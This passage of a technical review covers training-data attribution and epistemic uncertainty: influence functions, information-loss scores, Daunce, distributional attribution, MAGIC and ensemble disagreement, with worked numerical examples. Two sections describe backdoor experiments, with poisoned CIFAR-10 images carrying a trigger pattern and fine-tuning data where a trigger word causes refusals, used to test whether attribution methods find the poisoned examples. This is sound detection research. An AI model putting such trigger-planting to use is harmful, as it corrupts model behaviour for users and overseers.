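A training example's score for loss can have the opposite sign from its score for entropy. Suppose a question has two possible answers and removing an example lowers the logit of the correct one by 0.1. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, that probability falls to 0.891. The loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) rises by 0.010, and the entropy rises by 0.020 nats. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.2, that probability falls to 0.184. The loss again rises, by 0.081, but the entropy falls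 by 0.022 nats, because the wrong answer was already more probable and becomes more so.

Choosing entropy as $g$ would give the right sign, but the result would still describe only one setting of the network's weights, so it would leave out epistemic uncertainty. For example, if all four of model A's labels were 0, its posterior mean would be 0 and it would fit every example exactly. Each $\nabla L_i$ would be zero, so each example's influence on any $g$ would also be zero. Yet removing one example would still raise the epistemic variance from 0.20 to 0.25.

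The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible. Nickl and colleagues note that deep networks may never reach a minimum, for instance because of early stopping. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that the Hessians of deep networks are also non-invertible. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which amounts to penalising distance from the trained weights. Influence functions accurately approximate retraining for linear and other simple models, but Park and colleagues found that they were much less accurate for neural networks trained on standard image and language tasks.

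### Prediction error times variance

Nickl and colleagues' memory-perturbation equation describes how deleting a training example changes both the prediction and its variance. Bayes' rule multiplies in the likelihood of each example, so dividing by an example's likelihood removes it. For a Gaussian, this means subtracting the example's contributions to the precision and to the precision times the mean. In model A these are 5 and 4, and each example contributes 1 to both. Removing one example leaves 4 and 3, so the variance becomes 1/4 and the mean becomes 3/4.

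For linear regression, the change in the prediction at the removed example's own input is exactly

$$f_i(w^{\setminus i}) - f_i(w) = v_i^{\setminus i}\, e_i$$

where $w^{\setminus i}$ are the weights after the removal, $e_i$ is the original prediction minus the label, and $v_i^{\setminus i}$ is the variance of the prediction after the removal. In model A this gives 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05, the true change that the influence function underestimated. A model is therefore most sensitive to an example that it predicts badly and about which the other data say little.

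Because a neural network has no exact Gaussian posterior from which to subtract an example's contribution, Nickl and colleagues treat each training step as an update to an approximate posterior. They estimate the effect of deleting an example by taking a step on it in the opposite direction. With a Laplace approximation, this reproduces the influence function. Other approximations give measures that also work during training, before the network reaches a minimum.

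On three datasets, each with a different architecture, the estimated changes in predictions ranked training examples in roughly the same order as the changes measured by actual retraining. Most examples had little effect on the model when removed, and the few with large effects were often mislabelled or ambiguous.

Variance contributes to sensitivity in this product, but the product does not measure how much an example lowers variance. An example that the model fits perfectly has no error and therefore no sensitivity, even if the model would be far less certain without it. The other part of the equation captures this effect by subtracting the second derivatives of the removed example's loss from the precision. In linear regression, the amount subtracted does not depend on the example's label.

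### Information loss

Tailor and colleagues score examples by this effect on the variance. They call their score for a subset $S$, the rise in entropy when one withholds it, information loss. For a Gaussian it reduces to

$$I_{\text{loss}}(S) = \tfrac12 \log \frac{v_*(D\setminus S)}{v_*(D)}$$

where $v_*$ is the epistemic variance at the query, given the data in brackets. Removing one of model A's examples raises this variance from 0.20 to 0.25, so the example scores ½ ln 1.25 = 0.11 nats.

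All four examples are identical, so each scores 0.11 nats and the scores add up to 0.45. Removing all four together loses ½ ln 5 = 0.80 nats. The first removal loses 0.11, the second 0.14, the third 0.20 and the last 0.35, because the remaining copies partly make up for each loss and there are fewer of them each time. Influence functions score a group by adding its members' scores, so they leave out these interactions. Information loss includes them when it is computed for the whole group.

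An ordinary trained network has only one setting of its weights, $\hat w$, so there is no posterior to supply these variances. Tailor and colleagues' stand-in, a regression on the network's gradients, comes from approximating the network with a function that is linear in its weights near $\hat w$:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, \hat w) + \nabla_w f(x, \hat w)^\top (w - \hat w)$$

With the gradients as features, the equivalent Gaussian process measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients:

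$$k(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x, \hat w)^\top\, \nabla_w f(x', \hat w)$$

Two photographs are similar in this sense if the same small change to the weights would change the network's output on both. This similarity measure is called the neural tangent kernel. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) had also combined such a kernel with influence functions, but to compute epistemic variance, whereas Tailor and colleagues use it to divide the credit for reducing that variance among training examples. A classifier has one output per class, so in two of their three experiments they use the logit of the query's correct class.

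### Choosing a subset

Finding the 500 examples whose joint removal would lose the most information is impractical, because there are far too many combinations and each calculation involves the rest of the training set. Tailor and colleagues therefore also define information gain, the fall in entropy that would come from training on $S$ alone:

$$I_{\text{gain}}(S) = \tfrac12 \log \frac{k(x_*, x_*)}{v_*(S)}$$

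On its own, one of model A's examples lowers the variance from 1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.35 nats. Its information loss was only 0.11 nats because an example reduces uncertainty less when three other copies of it are present.

The two scores agree when labels are noisy. Tailor and colleagues prove that, for subsets of a fixed size, both approach the same expression as $\sigma^2$ grows:

$$\frac{1}{2\,k(x_*, x_*)\,\sigma^2}\sum_{i \in S} k(x_i, x_*)^2$$

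The remaining error shrinks as $1/\sigma^4$. In model A with a noise variance of 100, the gain is 0.00498 nats, the loss is 0.00483, and the formula gives 0.00500. With labels that noisy, the other three examples barely narrow the posterior, so including them makes little difference. In a test on two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, subsets chosen by information gain recovered almost all the information loss once the noise variance reached 10,000.

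The search itself is greedy, which means that it picks one example at a time and never revisits a choice. Each pick is the example that would most reduce the variance at the query, given those already chosen. The reduction is

$$\frac{c_x^2}{\sigma^2 + v_x}$$

where $c_x$ is the covariance between the candidate's prediction and the query's, and $v_x$ is the variance of the candidate's own prediction. Suppose the query has features (1, 0.8), the prior and noise variances are 1, and the candidates are two copies of (1, 0) and one example with (0, 1). The first pick is a copy, which lowers the variance by 0.50, compared with 0.32 for (0, 1). The second copy would lower it by only another 0.17, so the next pick is (0, 1). A method that adds up individual scores would take both copies.

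This preference for variety disappears in the limit where the two scores are equal, because the shared formula is a plain sum over examples. With a noise variance of 100, the greedy search also selects both copies. That is sensible if the labels are that noisy, since a second reading of the same thing is then almost as useful as the first. But Tailor and colleagues chose the noise variance from a range of $10^{-6}$ to $10^6$ by how well the scores performed on held-out data, so it is not an estimate of label noise, and the size of a score in nats depends on it.

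They also state that information gain is submodular, meaning that an example never adds more information when other examples are already present. Greedy selection would then achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Information about the whole function is submodular, but information about a single query isn't always. For a query with features (1, 0) and prior and noise variances of 1, an example with features (0, 1) leaves the variance at 1 because it concerns only the second weight. But if an example with (1, 1) has already lowered the variance to 0.67, adding (0, 1) lowers it to 0.60 because it helps separate the effects of the two weights. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for every dataset, although greedy selection may still work well in practice.

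Storing the gradients is another obstacle, since 50,000 training images and a network with ten million weights would produce 500 billion numbers. Tailor and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to 4,096 numbers for their image models and 20,480 for a language model, while approximately preserving inner products. In the version that needs the least computation, they also drop $v_x$ from the formula above, which overstates each reduction by a fraction $v_x/\sigma^2$. Each greedy step then becomes a search for the stored vector with the largest squared inner product with a given query vector, and existing databases can do that quickly.

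### Removal, backdoors and coresets

In the first of three experiments, Tailor and colleagues took test inputs that a network classified correctly, removed the highest-scoring training examples of the same class, retrained from the same initial weights, and counted how many of the inputs the new network misclassified. They used 100 test inputs for each of two image datasets and 50 for RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, removing up to 300 examples chosen by any version of their method caused more errors than removing those chosen by any baseline. On CIFAR-10, with up to 1,200 examples removed, the results were very close to those of TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, which also uses compressed gradients. On RTE, an influence function with an approximate Hessian generally did better than their method when few examples were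 removed.

The second experiment had a known answer. Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to the next class. The network learned to misclassify test images that contained the pattern. For each such test image, there were 50 altered training images for a method to find. Recall is the share of these among a method's top 50 results, and reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first one found, averaged over queries:

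| Method | Recall | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Influence function | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Similarity of last-layer features | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Information loss found every altered image, but feature similarity, a baseline that computes only the cosine similarity between the network's internal features for two images, found 98.5% of them. The information scores also depend on similarity to the query, so the experiment cannot show that measuring uncertainty made them work.

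The third experiment used the scores to choose a coreset, a small subset on which to train a new network. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the subset chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random subset, 23.2% for the influence function and 15.7% for TRAK. Information loss did much worse than information gain, as one might expect from a score designed for removals. The baselines did poorly largely because they chose too many images of some classes. Making them choose equally from every class helped considerably, but they still did worse than information gain.

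These experiments measure errors, retrieval and accuracy, but none checks whether removing training examples raises a network's uncertainty by the amount the score implies. Even an accurate score for the stand-in could differ from the change in the deployed model's uncertainty. Suppose, with two classes, the stand-in's distribution for the logit is centred on 0. Averaging over it gives a 50/50 prediction whatever the variance, so a removal that raises the variance from 0.20 to 0.25 leaves the total entropy at 0.693 nats and changes only the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If the deployed model reports the softmax entropy from its single setting of the weights, that entropy need not change either.

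### From shared uncertainty to influence

One can also run the connection in the opposite direction and use uncertainty to find influential examples. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, start from a trained model with weights $w_0$ and make $K$ slightly different copies of it. Each copy trains further on a random subset of the data, with a modified loss for each example:

$$L_i(w) - L_i(w_0) - 2\xi_i\,\nabla L_i(w_0)^\top(w - w_0)$$

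The multiplier $\xi_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At its average value of ½, the last term cancels the example's gradient at $w_0$, so the example gives the weights no initial push. Any other value gives them a small push of random size, either along that gradient or against it. The copies are therefore scattered around the original model, whether or not the original training reached a minimum.

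The attribution score for training example $i$ and test example $j$ is the covariance of their losses across the copies. If both losses tend to rise in the same copies and fall in the same copies, the two examples depend on the weights in similar ways. Pan and colleagues show that, for small perturbations, the expected covariance is proportional to

$$\nabla L_i(w_0)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_j(w_0)$$

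This covariance is the influence function for the test loss, up to sign and a constant, and it doesn't require computing or inverting a Hessian. When $i$ and $j$ are the same example, the covariance is the variance of that example's loss, which measures its uncertainty.

Pan and colleagues graded the scores with the linear datamodeling score, introduced by Park and colleagues, using 2,000 random halves of CIFAR-10. For each half, they added up the scores of its examples and compared the sum with the output of a model trained on that half. The grade is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over test images. With 200 copies, each trained on 30% of the data, Daunce scored 0.124. Replacing covariance with correlation, which limits the effect of examples with unusually large gradients, raised this to 0.130. Daunce did better than TRAK and LoGra, another method that compresses gradients,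 and was about level with an influence function that used a more accurate Hessian. Still, a rank correlation of 0.13 is weak. Adding more copies helped less and less, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.16.

They also tested the method on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics examples, then repeated the training without the 500 to 3,000 examples that each attribution method ranked as most influential. The model failed more of the problems it had previously solved when they removed Daunce's selections than when they removed LoGra's. In a similar test of instruction following with Llama-3.1-8B, Daunce did slightly worse than LoGra when they removed 5,000 of 20,000 examples, but better when they removed more.

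Because Daunce can work from losses alone, Pan and colleagues also applied it to three of OpenAI's GPT models without access to their weights. They had altered 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples so that a trigger word produced a refusal. For test questions that set off the refusal, the training examples Daunce ranked highest consistently included altered ones. They illustrate this with sample questions but give no recall figure, so this result is hard to compare with the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment.

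Daunce explains which examples affect a loss, so its scores are not explanations of uncertainty, even though it computes them from uncertainty. A related identity does reach uncertainty. Kreer and colleagues start from the exact relation between the posterior average of any output $g$ and the importance of an example:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g(w)]}{d\beta_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L_i(w),\, g(w)\big)$$

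The average and covariance are over the posterior. Applying this relation to a prediction $f$ and to its square gives the effect on the epistemic variance:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Var}[f]}{d\beta_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L_i,\, (f - \bar f\,)^2\big)$$

where $\bar f$ is the posterior mean of $f$. An example lowers the variance if its loss is high in the same models whose predictions are far from the mean, because giving it more importance makes those models less probable. In model A the covariance is 0.04, so the estimated effect of removing an example is a rise of 0.04. The true rise is 0.05.

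The second identity also shows that, with a squared loss, the label affects the covariance only through the skewness of the posterior. A Gaussian posterior has no skewness, which is why the labels dropped out of the regression formula. The posterior of a neural network may well be skewed, and then the labels would matter, but sampling from it is a practical problem. Kreer and colleagues sample only near the trained weights, with a penalty for moving away, and say there is no rigorous understanding yet of how to choose the penalty's strength.

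### When an example raises uncertainty

Tailor and colleagues score examples without using labels, so a mislabelled photograph of a frog gets the same credit for reducing uncertainty as a correctly labelled one with the same gradient. They present this partly as an advantage, since influence functions often rank outliers and mislabelled examples highly even when these explain a prediction poorly. But the scores can never be negative, so the method cannot find examples that make a model less certain.

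A training example can increase a model's uncertainty about the weight if the model estimates its noise variance from the labels. Suppose model A has a fifth example whose label is so far from the others that the estimated noise variance is 4 with it and 1 without it. With the example, the precision is 1 + 5/4 = 2.25 and the epistemic variance is 0.44. Without it, the epistemic variance is 0.20.

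Wendl, Englesson and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting to Improve*, calculate this effect for Gaussian processes. For each example they estimate how its removal would change the predictive variance at a query:

$$u_i + \big(1 + k_*^\top A^{-2} k_*\big)\,\Delta_i\sigma^2, \qquad A = K + \sigma^2 I$$

The first term, $u_i$, is the effect with the noise variance held fixed, which Wendl and colleagues show is never negative. $\Delta_i\sigma^2$ is the change in the estimated noise variance, which does depend on the labels. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of this change on the prediction, and the other term in the brackets represents its effect on how much information the remaining examples provide. Wendl and colleagues call the whole second part aleatoric, although some of it is a change in epistemic variance.

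Wendl and colleagues' algorithm removes the example with the most negative total, estimates the noise again, and repeats until no removal is predicted to lower the variance in a chosen region of inputs. In four regression tasks, this improved both calibration and accuracy in that region, although deleting data to lower a variance estimate could easily make a model overconfident. On one task, which used stock-market data, predictions over the full range of inputs became underconfident. The method was designed for cases where the model is wrong in some way, such as assuming equal noise everywhere, and its benefits depend on the model being wrong.

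Whether an example raises or lowers epistemic uncertainty can also depend on how that uncertainty is defined. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) describes an alternative to the posterior variance. The alternative is the variance of the predictions after refitting the model without one random example, multiplied by the number of examples. If all four of model A's labels are 1, every removal gives the same prediction of 0.75, so this measure is zero. If the labels are 10, −10, 10 and −10, the predictions are −2.5 or 2.5, and the measure is 4 × 6.25 = 25. The posterior variance with known noise is 0.2 in both cases.

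Under definitions of this kind, examples with a large influence on a prediction increase its uncertainty, because the prediction depends heavily on whether they happened to be in the training set. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* makes this connection and suggests using it to find the data points responsible for a model's uncertainty. So a single unusual photograph may be credited with reducing uncertainty under information loss but with increasing it under resampling. Neither result is wrong, because information loss compares the posterior with and without the photograph, while the resampling measure reflects how much the prediction would vary between datasets.

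### Comparing two training sets

All these methods score examples for one model at a time. To explain why model B is more uncertain than model A, one would have to compute the same score on both training sets, with the same query, output and noise variance. Tuning the noise variance separately for each model can change the uncertainty a great deal, even if the data stay the same. With model A's four examples, increasing the noise variance from 1 to 10 raises the epistemic variance from 0.20 to 0.71 and the entropy by 0.64 nats.

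Suppose those settings match. Model B had four examples with feature 0.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.5, so its entropy was 0.46 nats higher than model A's. Both started from a variance of 1. The total information gain was 0.80 nats from A's data and 0.35 nats from B's, and the difference accounts for the whole 0.46.

Scores for single examples don't add up to this difference. Each of A's examples has an information loss of 0.11 nats and each of B's has 0.07, and four times the unrounded gap is only 0.18 nats. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding an example over every possible order of the examples. Each of A's examples then gets 0.20 nats and each of B's gets 0.09, which add up to the correct totals. With large datasets, one would have to sample orders or score whole groups, such as all the photographs of magpies.

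A harder problem is that similarity depends on the network used to measure it, even when networks make identical predictions. The toy network that predicts $w_1 w_2 x$ is an example. With weights (1, 1), its gradient at $x = 1$ is (1, 1), so the input's similarity to itself is 2. With weights (2, ½), the predictions are the same, but the gradient is (½, 2) and the similarity is 4.25. Tailor and colleagues encounter this problem in their removal and backdoor experiments on images, where they rewrote each trained network in an equivalent form before computing gradients. This change preserves the network's predictions but rescales its gradients.

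One could separate the two influences by combining each training set with each network's gradients. In this table, B's gradients are twice as large as A's, and the entries are epistemic variances at the same query:

| | A's gradients | B's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A's training data | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| B's training data | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The entropy rises by 0.69 nats from the top left to the bottom right. When the data change first, the data account for 0.46 nats of this rise and the gradients for 0.24. When the gradients change first, the data account for 0.61 nats and the gradients for only 0.08. Both orders are legitimate, so neither the data nor the gradients have a single correct share.

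The gradients also depend on the data, because they are computed from the trained weights, which may themselves result from training on B's examples. Exchanging the datasets while holding the gradients fixed therefore leaves out the data's effect on what the network learned to treat as similar. Including that effect requires retraining the networks with the datasets exchanged and measuring their uncertainty directly.

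One such run per network would not be enough, because training is random. Standard attribution methods predict how newly trained models would behave on average, not how one particular model would have behaved with different data (*MAGIC*, 2025). Even that average can miss an effect on uncertainty. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) identifies training examples that greatly change the distribution of an output across training runs without necessarily changing its mean.

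## Same data, different uncertainty: random seeds and model size

When two models are trained on the same data, any difference in their uncertainty must come from something else, such as the random seed or the size of the network.

### How a seed survives training

Training removes only some of the randomness that comes from a network's initial weights and data order. For example, suppose a logistic regression with the logit $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained without weight decay on examples that all have features (1, 0), 88% of them labeled 1. Wherever $w_1$ starts, training moves it to about 2, the logit for a probability of 0.88. But $w_2$ stays at its initial value, because it doesn't affect any training prediction. If one seed sets $w_2$ to 0.5 and another sets it to −0.5, the two models' logits at the query (1, 1) are about 2.5 and 1.5, and their entropies are 0.27 and 0.48 nats.

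*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* works out the size of this effect for linear regression with more weights than examples and no label noise. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian with variance $\alpha^2$ and training runs to convergence, the variance of the predictions across seeds is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = \alpha^2\,\lVert P x_* \rVert^2$$

where $Px_*$ is the part of the query that is perpendicular to every training input. With training inputs of (1, 0) and a query of (1, 1), that part is (0, 1), so the variance is $\alpha^2$. The Bayesian posterior has the same formula with the prior variance in place of $\alpha^2$. An ensemble whose initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore has a hundredth of the variance that a prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give. Neither the data nor the architecture accounts for that gap. In simulations with 60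 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

The order of the examples also matters in a deep network, because the loss has many minima and early steps can decide which one training approaches. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared the effects of initial weights and data order in ensembles of small language models that predict text one character at a time. It measured disagreement by the spread, which is the typical member's loss minus the loss after averaging the members' logits. Varying only the initial weights produced nearly all of the spread, and varying the data order as well added only about 4%.

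They also took partly trained networks, made copies, and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully independent runs, the copies lost a share of the spread that roughly follows

$$0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}$$

where $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the copies had in common. Sharing the first half of training costs 63% of the spread, but sharing the first 0.5% costs only about 8%. So different initial weights alone produce about 96% of the disagreement, and different data orders after a brief shared start produce about 92%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because either source is nearly sufficient without the other. It would make little sense to ask how much of a difference between two runs came from each.

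### How data shift the distribution of models

Since retraining on the same data gives a different network each time, a dataset determines a distribution of trained networks. Distributional attribution, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues introduced, asks how that distribution changes when an example $z$ is missing. Let $m(w)$ be some output of a network with weights $w$, such as a logit. The influence of $z$ is then

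$$\Delta\big(\text{distribution of } m(w) \text{ given } D,\ \ \text{distribution of } m(w) \text{ given } D \setminus z\big)$$

and one can choose what $\Delta$ measures. It can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one must move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose every seed gives a logit of 2 for some query. Removing one photograph lowers it to 1.5 for every seed, so the mean changes by 0.5 and the variance stays at zero. Removing a different photograph lowers the logit to 1 for half the seeds and raises it to 3 for the other half, so the mean stays at 2 but the variance rises to 1. A method that tracks only the mean would give this second photograph no influence. Yet removing it raises the entropy from 0.37 nats to 0.58 in half of the networks and lowers it to 0.19 in the other half, so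 whether the photograph made a network more or less certain depends on the seed.

To avoid retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the effect of a removal while the original network trains, a technique known as unrolled differentiation. At each step $t$ they update a vector $r_t$, which records how the current weights would differ if the example counted for less:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\, g_t$$

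Here $\eta$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The vector $g_t$ is the example's contribution to the gradient, which is zero when the example is not in the batch. Each step carries over the existing difference, altered by the curvature of the loss, and the example adds to it whenever it appears. Adding the final $r$ to the trained weights estimates the weights the same run would have produced without the example. Repeating this for many seeds estimates the new distribution.

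With a constant Hessian and gradient, the recursion stops changing $r$ when it equals $H^{-1}g$, the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with many minima, provided that the step sizes shrink suitably and the loss meets some conditions. The recursion and the influence function can still differ in directions where the loss is flat. On a concrete-strength dataset, the predictions of the two methods reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

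In a regression with one input, removing one training example changed the mean prediction most, while removing a different one changed the distribution of predictions across seeds most. Removing the second example shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, influence functions were used to find images whose removal would lower the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining without those images confirmed this effect.

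They then removed a random tenth of the data in 20 different ways, retrained with 50 seeds each time, and ranked the 20 removals once by their effect on the mean and once by their effect on the variance. Averaged over queries, the top two removals in each ranking overlapped by 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, close to the 10% expected from two unrelated rankings. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since a variance estimated from 50 seeds is typically off by about 20%. Still, unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance to some extent, while influence functions with exact or approximate Hessians mostly failed. A method that predicts average outputs well may therefore be poor at identifying which data make the outputs vary.

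Noise is an even bigger problem for single training examples. Removing one hardly shifts the distribution, so the correlation between predicted and actual effects was near zero when individual runs were compared. It approached 90% with averages over hundreds of seeds.

### Fixing the seed

*MAGIC* starts from the same randomness but removes it. Let $f$ be the output of a network retrained on an altered dataset, and $\hat f$ an attribution method's prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

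$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[f]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

A better attribution method can shrink the reducible part, but the irreducible part is variation between seeds, which no method can attribute to data. Suppose that after some photographs are gone, half of the seeds give an entropy of 0.3 nats and half give 0.5. Predicting 0.45 has an error of 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125. Predicting the true average of 0.40 still has an error of 0.01. (This irreducible error is different from aleatoric uncertainty. It has nothing to do with noisy labels, and knowing the seed would remove it.)

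In what *MAGIC* calls the single-model setting, the initial weights and the order of the data stay fixed, so the output depends only on the importance of each training example, and the irreducible part is zero. The question is how this particular network would have behaved if trained on different data.

The method computes the influence function exactly, as the derivative of the final output with respect to each training example's importance. It works backwards through the recorded training steps, so one pass gives the effect of all the training examples on one test output. The recursion that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use works forwards and gives the effect of one example or group on every output. The backward version needs less computation to explain one prediction, but each further prediction needs another pass. A pass takes three to five times as long as training the network, which came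 to 15 minutes on one processor for CIFAR-10.

The main test was to predict losses after removing a random 1% of the training data. For a ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses after actual retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms. Accuracy fell as more data were removed, up to 20%, because a derivative is most accurate for small changes.

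The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the importance of examples, and many standard procedures don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot account for data seen during those steps.

None of these experiments predicted entropy, although the method works with any differentiable output. For a question about uncertainty, fixing the seed has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the answer can depend on the seed. In the example where a removal sends half the logits to 1 and half to 3, the method would show, correctly, that the same photograph lowered the entropy of one network and raised that of another. It is also unclear what a shared seed means for two models with entirely different training sets. If one model was trained on 50,000 photographs and the other on 40,000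 different ones, they cannot share a data order.

### Disagreement falls as networks grow

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) tests two expectations about ensembles of networks. The more familiar one is that the networks should disagree less as training data increases. The other is that larger networks should disagree more, since a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. The paper measures epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the prediction and the weights.

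The first experiments used ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then fell as it grew further. With large training sets, misclassified test images had clearly higher uncertainty than correctly classified ones, but with small training sets the two groups had similar uncertainty.

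To vary size too, they trained networks with two hidden layers over a grid of widths and training-set sizes. They used both ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units during prediction and treats each pass as a different network. On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell with more data at every width, as expected, but it also fell with greater width at every training-set size. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty didn't consistently rise or fall with width or training-set size. It was low for wide networks trained on few images, where theory predicts a peak. This low region is the "hole" in the paper's title. Overfitting doesn't obviously explain it, since wider networks were generally more accurate for the same training set.

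The fixed number of passes through the data may partly explain this. If the batch size is the same, a network trained on 100 images gets far fewer updates than one trained on 50,000. All ten members may then still make vague predictions, which have low mutual information. But this can't be the whole explanation, because narrow networks trained on equally few images disagreed more.

The hole affected the detection of unfamiliar images. Fellaji and Pennerath used epistemic uncertainty to tell CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the networks had not been trained on. For wide networks trained on few images, uncertainty was lower on average for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images, so the test did worse than chance. The same happened for narrow networks trained on many images, a result Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

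### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for the effect of width, based on a phenomenon that Kirsch had described informally in 2021. Suppose one trains many networks, divides them into groups of equal size, and treats each group's average prediction as a single member of a larger ensemble. By the chain rule for mutual information, the disagreement among all the networks splits into two parts:

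$$\underbrace{I(y; k, j)}_{\text{all networks}} = \underbrace{I(y; k)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{I(y; j \mid k)}_{\text{within groups}}$$

where $k$ is a randomly chosen group and $j$ a randomly chosen network within it. For example, take four networks, two of which predict (0.9, 0.1) and two (0.1, 0.9). Their total disagreement is 0.368 nats. If each group contains two networks that agree, all 0.368 nats lie between the groups. If each group contains one of each kind, both groups average to (0.5, 0.5), and an observer who sees only the averages finds no disagreement at all.

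As groups get larger, they become more like the mixed ones. A growing group's average prediction approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce. That average is the same for every group, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. The total disagreement approaches a fixed value, so in the limit all of it is within the groups. This part of Kirsch's account is proved, and the proof requires little more than the law of large numbers and nothing specific to neural networks. Kirsch finds the same pattern in ensembles of random forests, which are themselves ensembles of decision trees.

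In a toy regression with four training points, Kirsch increased the size of ten groups from 1 to 64 networks each, and the disagreement between groups shrank, even far from the data. In a larger experiment, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of 12. (A caption calls the classifiers ResNet-50s, but the training details describe a smaller type, Wide-ResNet-28-1.) As the groups grew, the mutual information for photographs of house numbers concentrated near zero and was slightly less useful for distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 images.

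The second experiment exaggerates the effect because the number of groups falls as their size rises. Small disagreements behave like variances, and the variance measured across $S$ groups is on average only $(S-1)/S$ of what it would be across an unlimited number. Averaging 12 networks divides the variance by 12, and going from 24 groups to two nearly halves the measured variance again, so the expected fall is about 23-fold rather than 12-fold. The toy regression does not have this problem because it always uses ten groups.

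### Is a wide network an ensemble?

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network works like one of these groups, though this has no proof, unlike the limit argument. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, which could act much like averaging many smaller networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree for the reason just described.

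As a test, Kirsch repeated the MNIST width experiment with ensembles of ten. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest were 128 times as wide. Fashion-MNIST served as the unfamiliar data. The last column gives the probability that a random clothing image has higher mutual information than a random digit, so 0.5 would be chance:

| Width | Disagreement on MNIST (nats) | Disagreement on Fashion-MNIST (nats) | MNIST accuracy | Detection of clothing images |
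|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 98.5% | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 98.7% | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 |

Disagreement falls while accuracy barely changes, which fits the hypothesis, but the size of the drop fits less well. If a network 128 times as wide averaged 128 times as many independent sub-networks, disagreement should fall about 128-fold. It fell fourfold on digits and twofold on clothing, with almost no drop beyond a width of 32. Sub-networks that train together may share many errors, which averaging doesn't remove, so the hypothesis can accommodate these results even though it didn't predict them.

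The last column is also a reason not to overstate the harm. Mutual information for clothing images halved, but it distinguished them from digits slightly better than before because it fell for digits too. Ranking images by uncertainty would still work with the wide ensemble, but a threshold chosen for the narrow one would fail.

Kirsch also connects the hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, but calls the link speculative. According to Kirsch, such networks all converge to the same function whatever their initial weights, so disagreement vanishes. This seems too strong, because in that theory an infinitely wide network behaves like a linear model during training, and the formula in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows that linear models with different initial weights still disagree wherever the data leave a direction undetermined. The disagreement vanishes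 only if the initial outputs are close to zero.

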